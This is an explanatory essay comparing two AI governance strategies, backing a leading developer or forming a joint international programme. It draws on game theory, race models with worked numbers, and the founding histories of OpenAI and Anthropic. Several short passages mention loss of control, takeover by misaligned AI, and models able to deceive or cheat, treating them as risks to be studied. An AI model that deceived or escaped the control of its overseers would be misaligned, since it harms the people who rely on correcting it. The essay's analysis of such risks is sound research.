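# Backing a champion or building together: two strategies for the race to transformative AI

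## Two strategies for a race to build transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. Many people who study the attempt fear that it has become a reckless race, in which each developer goes faster or takes fewer precautions because others might succeed first. One remedy is to choose the developer with the best intentions and help it win. The opposite remedy is to bring the rivals into a joint programme, so that none of them needs to win.

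Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI, named both strategies in July 2022 in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022). The paper lists fifteen approaches to steering advanced AI, each with a slogan that Maas called oversimplified. The "partisan" slogan begins "Pick a champion to support in the race", and adds that the champion should build the technology safely, in the service of good values, or both. The "coalitional" slogan is "Create a joint TAI/AGI program to support, to avert races and share benefits". The other entries include technical safety work, several kinds of regulation, delaying the technology or never building it, scepticism, and a final placeholder for approaches Maas had not thought of.

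Maas meant to write a chapter on each approach, with its assumptions, its internal disagreements and its historical precedents. He never published them. His page on the Effective Altruism Forum shows two instalments, both dated 2 July 2022, and when a reader asked about the rest, he replied that a long report was still in draft. In November 2023 he announced literature reviews on metaphors, definitions and research topics in *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts*, but none of them is the promised report. The two strategies therefore have names and slogans but no standard exposition, so any account of them has to draw on people who have proposed particular versions.

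People may not have to choose between the two strategies. One reader told Maas that people should do more or less everything on the list. Maas agreed that a mixture makes sense while so much is uncertain, but pointed out that partisan work might tie a whole community to one actor and so hinder coalition-building. He seems right, because a group that has spent years helping one laboratory or government get ahead would have trouble hosting talks with that actor's rivals.

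### What counts as a champion, and what counts as joint

A champion is the company, country or bloc that a strategy backs to build transformative AI first. Supporters of a company can work for it, invest in it, or lobby for rules that suit it. Supporters of a country have more powerful tools, such as public money and export controls that slow a rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the best-known proposal for a bloc, an American-led effort modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project. Under this proposal, a coalition of democracies would build the most powerful AI first and use it to protect liberal democracy.

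The "and/or" in Maas's partisan slogan joins two quite different qualifications for a champion. People who mainly fear accidents want the developer with the most careful engineers, while those who mainly fear dictatorship want the one with the most trustworthy owners or government, and these may not be the same developer.

"Joint" is even vaguer. In its most ambitious sense, it means one merged project. Maas's 2023 review of the field, *Advanced AI Governance*, lists the particle-physics laboratory CERN, the ITER fusion project, the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project as precedents for large scientific collaboration. But in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves much unspecified. He distinguishes a project that consolidates existing AI development from one that runs alongside it, and expects very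 different outcomes from the two. Merging all the leading developers would end the race between them, while adding a separate laboratory may only create another competitor.

Rivals can also keep separate projects under common limits. They might agree on pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Such an agreement needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. A third possibility is to pool only particular resources, such as chips, money or safety research.

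Any of these arrangements can include benefit-sharing, which gives others part of the wealth, technology or access that advanced AI brings. Power-sharing goes further and gives them a say over how developers build and use the AI. A country could receive generous benefits and still have no vote on whether developers take a dangerous step.

Whether a project counts as a coalition or a champion can depend on whether the government judging it is a member. A joint programme of the United States and its allies is a coalition to its members, but to the Chinese government it is a champion backed by several countries.

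### Why arriving first might matter

Most arguments for winning concern systems beyond the first transformative AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Superintelligence could follow AGI quickly if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, which then did the next round of research faster. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion.

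The loop matters to the race because it could turn a small lead over the next developer, in capability or in time, into a huge one. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for a military advantage of this kind. Capability would have to jump too fast for other states to catch up or interfere in time, and the new system would have to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear retaliation. Transformative AI that spread gradually through economies, as steam power did, would probably meet neither condition, and other states could keep rough parity.

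Some people doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. They add that a government that fears a disarming first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis, whether or not the fear is justified.

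### Why racing might be dangerous

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race between countries: the rival may win, the race may start a war by automating military decisions and making the balance of power hard to judge, and humanity may lose control of the systems it builds. The last danger depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Racing makes this danger worse because each developer has a reason to deploy a system before solving alignment.

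Katzke and Futerman's list also includes war and loss of control, but its last danger is different and comes from winning the race. They argue that whoever controls a superintelligence strong enough to dominate other states would also hold unprecedented power at home, and that the winner's liberal democracy might not survive this.

Their argument is an internal critique. They grant the assumptions of people who want to race and conclude that a bigger prize makes the race more dangerous. If superintelligence would overpower a nuclear-armed state, that state has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. If capability would jump too fast for rivals to respond, the developer would also have very little time to notice and correct a failure of control.

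This argument is effective against anyone who believes the prize is enormous but gives little thought to how to win it. It is weaker against someone who expects alignment to be easy, or who thinks the rival will race regardless, because a race can be dangerous even if nobody can stop it. Katzke and Futerman answer that states could verify a ban, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would be separate from the economy. That premise is doubtful because the leading developers are companies that sell the same general-purpose models they are trying to improve.

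### Three games

People who argue about whether rivals can stop racing often use a simple game. Two players, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or to race. In the tables below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's number comes first. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player most wants to race while the other holds back, and least wants to hold back while the other races.

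| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a thought experiment about two captured criminals, each tempted to betray the other. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces it to the organisation's own work in the 1950s. Each player gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, though both would have got 3 if they had held back. Promises alone don't help, because each player would gain by breaking them.

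Chicken differs in one respect: a race by both sides is the worst outcome of all.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, illustrate the game of chicken with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive at a cliff and the first to swerve loses. In each of the game's two equilibria, one player races and the other gives way. A player can win by convincing the other that they will not turn, but both die if both are convincing.

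The stag hunt comes from a parable by Rousseau in which hunters who work together catch a stag, but one who doubts the others goes after a rabbit alone.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here, holding back is an equilibrium if both players do it, and it is the best one. Racing is also an equilibrium, because neither player wants to hold back alone. Each would stop racing if it trusted the other to stop, which is why Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

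The prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt have similar payoff tables. Swapping the ranking of the two worst outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma gives chicken, and swapping the two best gives a stag hunt. With both swaps, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. Choosing a table therefore means taking a position on two disputed questions: whether a mutual race is worse than losing, and whether winning by racing alone is better than having no race.

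Those positions largely determine which strategy to pick. In a prisoner's dilemma, backing a champion looks sensible unless somebody can enforce an agreement with penalties or rewards that change the payoffs. In chicken, a champion may gain by committing visibly and early, but it risks the worst outcome. In a stag hunt, a joint programme or a shared limit needs only assurance that the others will cooperate, which good verification might provide.

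Analysts therefore disagree about the table. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that reading. Babic and Wong think global competition over AI resembles a stag hunt, because one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it. That is true of openly available software but not of military dominance, which two rivals can't both have. The "stag" that Babic and Wong have in mind is largely trade and the avoidance of mistakes, so they and the RAND researchers may be describing different contests. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, makes a similar distinction, matching capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of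 safe practices to the stag hunt.

### How the risk of disaster changes the game

The numbers in a payoff table depend heavily on whether the author has counted catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides an example. In each round of its game, a player who develops unsafely gets 2.4 if the other player is safe and 2 if the other is unsafe. A player who develops safely gets 1 if the other is safe and 0.6 if not. There is no dilemma with these payoffs because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, which game theorists call deadlock.

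But unsafe play also builds up a private risk of losing everything. Before counting that risk, mutual unsafe play yields 68 over the whole race for every 59 from mutual safe play. If *p* is the chance that disaster wipes out an unsafe player's winnings, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if (1 − *p*) × 68 is less than 59, which happens when *p* exceeds about 13%. Above that level, both players would prefer mutual safety, but the unsafe choice still yields more in any single round.

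Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply the same consideration to a contest between two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and set the value of a safe win at 1. The cost of catastrophe, *C*, can be much larger than 1, since extinction would be worse than any defeat.

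A simplified calculation with their numbers shows the effect. It assumes that the states are evenly matched, that the loser gets nothing, and that a state racing alone is sure to arrive first. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is 0.70 when *C* is 1 and 0.40 when *C* is 3. Racing alone is therefore worth more than pausing together when *C* is below about 2.3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above that it is worth less, and the game is a stag hunt.

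The full model also allows for unequal capability, a smaller winner's advantage, and uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. It yields four "worlds". In one, both states pause whatever the other does; in another, both race. A third is the stag hunt. In the fourth, the front-runner pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake, an outcome that doesn't appear in the symmetrical tables above. Anyone who hopes that a responsible champion will use its lead to be careful must account for that laggard. A formal race model from 2013 examines how leads and safety interact. It also introduced the term enmity for how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1.

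Roussel and colleagues infer that a pause could serve each state's own interest if governments came to see loss of control as harmful enough. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), also at RAND, finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Neither result shows how large the risk is. Governments act on the risk they perceive, so two states that perceive different risks may believe they are playing different games.

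### Racing by mistake

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that the speed at which companies and countries are building AI does not show that going fast is their best selfish move. She imagines chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares the race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, with nobody sure whether a horse holds treasure or soldiers.

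The distinction matters because people use "it's a race" to justify imposing large risks on others and skipping negotiation. Both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race. Grace's point does not make it safe to stop, because in a stag hunt, a player whose rival is racing by mistake still does better to race than to hold back alone. But it does change the remedy. If a rival has misjudged its own interests, evidence and argument might persuade it to change course without anyone having to hand over a prize.

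### The facts on which the choice turns

Two broad comparisons address when each approach makes sense. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies. Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and those developers build defences against dangerous AI before others can misuse it. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or an allied coalition takes over or closely directs its AI companies and tries to win. Under a Global Moratorium, governments halt development above some level of capability.

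Strategic Advantage applies the champion strategy to states. Cooperative Development is harder to classify. It is meant to reduce racing, but it favours certain developers and avoids centralisation, so it isn't a joint programme in Maas's sense. A single international laboratory would combine the cooperation of Cooperative Development with the concentrated control of Strategic Advantage.

Martin and colleagues favour Cooperative Development when there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Strategic Advantage becomes more attractive when less than about five years remain or alignment is moderately hard, particularly if rivals won't cooperate. A moratorium is the best option if alignment is very hard, because then it does not matter who wins. It also becomes more attractive on extremely short timelines (their example, in December 2024, was 2027). They also argue that a state can switch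 from cooperation to either of the other strategies later, whereas one that has begun racing for dominance will struggle to win back trust. But they concede that a country can lose its lead by cooperating with a rival who acts in bad faith. Their mapping of strategies to conditions rests on judgement and assumes that all three strategies are feasible.

In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues rate nine visions of a successful transition to transformative AI on feasibility and three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power. Some policies, such as better cybersecurity at AI developers, are desirable under nearly every vision. But a larger American lead over China looks less valuable to anyone trying to preserve an international balance of power.

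Both comparisons make the choice of strategy depend on uncertain facts. Four of them come up again and again:

- How much time is left before AI becomes transformative, and is it enough to build institutions that do not yet exist?
- How hard is alignment, and would a developer be able to tell that it had failed?
- Would rivals agree to a deal, and could each of them check that the others were keeping it?
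- How much would the winner gain over everyone else, and for how long?

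## The 2013 race model: how a lead and a shared stake affect safety

In the three games above, a player either races or holds back. Real developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice. It shows how far ahead the leading developer has to be before it can be careful without falling behind, and how much this depends on what its rivals think they would lose by coming second.

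### The rules

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, that stays fixed during the race. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first.

Precautions therefore slow every team at the same rate, and a team that drops all of them gains 1 point. So a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a rival could gain by dropping every precaution.

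The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

| Outcome | Payoff to the winner | Payoff to each other team |
|---|---|---|
| The AI works | 1 | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster | 0 | 0 |

Here *e* is enmity. When it is at its maximum of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and give the teams no way to call off the race.

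### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. By going just below that level, the follower wins the race and gets an expected payoff (the average, weighted by probability) of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when

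*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the follower gives up if the leader's safety is at most the lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*). Choosing less safety than this would add risk without helping the leader win, and choosing more would lose it the race. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

This matches the result of Armstrong and colleagues, who explain that, at this level, the follower's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same formula as a special case of a more general model. They also give the follower's choice, which is 1 − *e* times the leader's safety. At that level, the follower would win if the leader became any more careful.

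The simple model also has equilibria in which the leader is less safe, because a follower certain to lose has no reason to prefer one safety level to another. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race, which leaves a single equilibrium. As the luck shrinks to zero, that equilibrium approaches the one in the 2013 paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. It would choose to do so because it would have a nearly 30% chance of success, whereas it values defeat at zero. The table shows how the results change with the lead and the enmity.

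| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

### Longer leads and lower enmity

People who back a champion are trying to lengthen the lead in the formula, and people who set up a joint programme are trying to reduce the enmity. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity, and doing both lowers the risk from 80% to 20%.

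At a given level of enmity, each extra bit of lead adds the same amount of safety until the leader is fully safe, whereas reducing enmity adds little safety at first and more as enmity falls. With a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.8 lowers the risk only from 80% to 75%, while reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the risk from 50% to zero. A joint programme between bitter rivals therefore has to reduce enmity a lot to make much difference to safety. A given gain in lead also adds more safety when enmity is already low.

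Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, agreeing on common aims, or merging into joint projects. Later researchers have added profit-sharing to the model for the same purpose. A merger can also widen or narrow the lead, and in this model a coalition that leaves out the front-runner can make the race more dangerous. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety is 0.2, so the risk is 80%. If the top two merge, their lead over the remaining team is at least 0.5, and the risk falls to 50% or less. If the second and third teams merge instead and reach 0.9 by pooling talent, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

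The derivation above used only the follower's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so this point does not come up in their paper, but it matters to anyone choosing a champion for its good intentions. A leader with no enmity, which wants AI to be safe and does not care who builds it, will still cut its safety to the lead divided by the *follower's* enmity, because otherwise the follower would win with even fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, and similarly find that a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

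### When backing a champion raises enmity

Supporters of a champion may lengthen its lead but also raise enmity by frightening its rivals. The leader's safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, so their help reduces risk only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity. For example, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a 60% risk. If supporters extend the lead to 0.3 and enmity rises to 0.75, the risk is still 60%. If enmity rises to 0.9 instead, the risk increases to 67%.

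Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can arise because states are already rivals or because losing this particular race would do them great harm. They doubt that even bitter enemies would cut many corners on safety to build a new fighter jet first, since coming second would do them little harm. Supporters who say that their champion will use AI to dominate everyone else give its rivals more to lose, and may well deepen the rivalry too. A champion that credibly promised to leave its rivals secure would add less to enmity.

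If enmity is already at its maximum of 1, it can't rise further within the model, so any extra lead helps. This might suggest that the case for backing a champion is strongest when relations are worst. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models a race that unfolds over time, reaches the opposite conclusion about some of those cases. If enmity is high and the follower is reasonably capable, the follower gambles on a risky technology while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. A longer lead reduces risk in this model when enmity is moderate, or when the follower is too weak for a gamble to succeed.

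### More teams, and teams that know more

The results so far depend on a particular lead. To compare situations without fixing the lead, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability tend to be large compared with what a team could gain by skimping on safety, so the risk is lower. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage, though they think the size of that advantage depends mostly on the technology itself.

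Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they reduce the leader's average lead over second place. If everyone's capability is public and μ and enmity are both 1, that lead falls from a third of a point with two teams to a sixth of a point with five, and the average risk rises from 67% to 83%.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is about how the teams' knowledge affects risk. They compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows the capabilities of all. Their formulas give the following risks for a race between two teams.

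| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, safety is always highest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Each team then sees its rival as just like itself, and a small cut in safety would only slightly improve its odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought this described AI research in 2013 fairly well, because research groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it.

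Either of the other two cases can be the more dangerous one. If teams know only their own capability, the strong ones are careful and the weak ones take risks. A reckless team then wins only if every team is weak, which is unlikely when μ is high. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak. At high enmity and high μ, making capabilities public therefore increases the danger, an effect that Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information".

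By the same reasoning, extra teams can lower the risk, which is an exception to the general rule. If teams know only their own capability, having more teams makes it less likely that all of them are weak. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

### When the better team can lose

The curse of too much information matters for any joint programme, because rivals who inspect each other's work also learn who is ahead. But the curse depends on the 2013 model's strong assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference.

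Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a probability. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the model becomes the 2013 model. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. When *m* is 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 wins about 95%.

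Cutting corners on safety improves a state's chances less when luck plays a bigger part in the race. As luck's role grows, states that know they are nearly level quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability are further apart on average, so a little luck changes their chances less and they adjust more slowly. Openness also has a benefit that does not depend on luck, since a state that can see it is far behind may stop competing.

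Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody is sure what will work, and more decisive near the end. If so, rivals should share information about their capabilities early and be more careful about sharing it later. This timing is difficult for a joint programme, because trust may take years to build and governments may agree to inspections only when the technology is close.

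Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers think reliable information might have prevented the race. Their own figures make this less convincing, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning it was ahead.

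They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. The loser is also likely to be the more reckless side. This weakens the case for backing a champion, since a careful front-runner cannot make its rivals' laboratories safe by beating them. In their simulations, a decisive race in which both sides can cause the disaster becomes extremely dangerous even at fairly low levels of enmity.

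### Companies that race towards something they do not want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, models a race between companies. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. This agrees with the 2013 model's result for public information.

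They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI carries a 60% risk of catastrophe, which every firm values at −2, and safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others. A firm that builds AGI with no rival then has an expected value of 0.4 − 1.2, or −0.8. But if a rival will build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects −1.2. If it enters with an even chance of winning, and its entry doesn't change the risk, it expects −1.0. So it enters, although both firms would prefer that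 nobody built AGI.

In that situation, a firm may gain by committing to go slowly and spend more on safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the researchers find that if the commitment is credible, the firm's competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

The 2013 model can produce a similar result. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, and so is its expected payoff. Now suppose the leader binds itself to complete safety. The follower can win with a safety level just below 0.9, and the leader, though beaten, expects about 0.45. It has more than doubled its payoff by losing. The promise has to be binding, because once the follower has settled on 0.9 the leader could shave a little off its own safety and win after all. With enmity of 1 the leader would get nothing from a rival's success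 and would never make such a promise. (A promise to step aside for a rival relies on similar reasoning.)

The Chicago model supports consolidation, which could mean either a dominant champion or a merged joint project. Its support for adding a new public laboratory is more qualified. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public laboratory can help in some circumstances, and the Harris School of Public Policy says such a laboratory could encourage private competitors to be more careful. The result depends on the public laboratory actually being cautious.

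Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, more computing power or money can reduce the risk, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. This could lend some support to backing a champion, provided that there are few firms.

### What a single decision leaves out

In the 2013 model, a disaster is no worse than the worst defeat. The two-state model of Roussel and colleagues allows for far worse disasters, and a smaller prize for winning helps there too. If the states are evenly matched and fairly sure of what superintelligence requires, then under the full formula a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. (The simplified calculation above gave 2.3 because it assumed that a state racing alone could not lose.) If the winner's advantage over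 the loser when no catastrophe occurs falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold drops to about 0.8. Reducing the stakes can therefore make a pause stable as well as make a race safer.

All these calculations assume that each player chooses once, but real developers see what their rivals do and respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence about these responses from 338 people who played a race in pairs over several rounds. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this pattern was less certain and lost statistical significance in one version of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and a setback in the game hurt only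 the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about races in which a disaster would harm everyone.

The option to wait can also slow a race. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can release a product now or later. If the firms use similar technology and learn little from private testing, each may wait for the other to release first and discover the dangers. But the firms in this model can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, so we can infer little from the result about an irreversible loss of control.

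Other omissions matter more for the choice between the strategies. The 2013 model fixes each team's capability in advance, so a rival cannot respond to a champion's growing lead by spending more, stealing its secrets or attacking it. In the model, each team also knows exactly how safe its system is. A real developer might believe that its system is 90% safe when the true figure is 40%, and a longer lead would correct the mistake only if the developer used the time to find it. Roussel and colleagues add that the need to win elections may push politicians towards choices that are bad for their country in the long run, and that the loser of a race may carry on and build its own superintelligence.

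The 2013 model assigns payoffs only to the teams. People outside the race who are deciding which team to back would also want to know how the winner would treat them, but the model gives them no reason to prefer one safe winner to another.

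## Backing a safety-minded company: OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cared a great deal about who won the race. Each group distrusted the leading developer of its day and set up a rival.

### Two companies founded on distrust

Google led the race in 2015, and had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before. That May, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that probably nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to get there first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December. It needed expensive computing from the beginning, and GeekWire reports that the launch announcement listed Amazon's cloud business as a donor, which surprised Microsoft's chief executive.

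Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor in 2019, and the deal helped produce the next split. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands, according to a *New Yorker* investigation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *OpenAI #16*. The top demand concerned a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company would stop competing with a safer rival and help it. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud to him.

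Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. According to Tech Brew, this account of the quarrel draws on his notes, so it mostly gives his side. Still, OpenAI's founders had started it as an alternative to a leader they distrusted, and within six years some of its senior staff had come to distrust OpenAI.

### The case for a careful company at the front

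The argument for backing a safety-minded company starts from the belief that somebody will build transformative AI anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) says that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. If so, the field becomes less cautious when careful people stay out of it.

The next claim is that safety-minded companies need to be near the front of the race. OpenAI's charter says that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". One reason is that safety researchers learn most from the strongest systems. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI reported that its best safety work had involved its most capable models. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models of the time, unlike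 current ones, could not deceive or cheat in any significant way.

A company at the front can do three things that an outsider can't. It can use its lead for safety, by testing a model for longer or holding it back. It can set norms, because other developers watch what the leading company does and may adopt the methods it publishes. And it can tell governments what the newest systems do before anyone else has seen them.

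These benefits require different degrees of success. A company can use a lead for safety only if it has one, and Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. In the 2013 race model, a small lead adds little safety unless enmity is also low. Informing governments requires access to a frontier model, but not first place. Setting norms falls somewhere in between. While the leading companies are this close, most of the case for backing a careful one has to rest on its influence over others.

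### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI first published its charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In it, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It therefore promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it expected that it would typically step aside once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

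The 2013 model shows why such a promise could make sense even for a selfish company. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is only 0.1, so the risk of disaster is 90% and the second team's expected payoff is 0.05. If the second team withdraws, the leader's nearest rival is 0.2 behind, and the leader's safety level rises to 0.4. The second team's expected payoff is then 0.2, four times its payoff from racing. If it also lends the leader its staff and computers, and this raises the leader's capability to 1.1, safety rises to 0.6 and the second team's expected payoff to 0.3.

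Assisting the leader matters as well as withdrawing from the race, because assistance lengthens its lead over the teams still racing. The charter's two conditions also matter. The second team has low enmity towards a "value-aligned" leader, and would otherwise have little reason to help. A leader that was not "safety-conscious" might go faster once it faced less competition.

The promise's weak point is the condition that triggers it. It applies only if the other project is ahead, but two developers a few months apart may each believe they are in front, since neither knows exactly what the other has built. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, and the founders of rival AI companies have usually started them because they thought the existing companies did not share theirs.

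OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, though it cited it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as a source of good incentives. It came closest to invoking it in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board approached Amodei about merging the two companies, as part of an effort to recruit him as chief executive. The idea did not get far, and nothing in the report suggests that the board thought Anthropic was closer to AGI.

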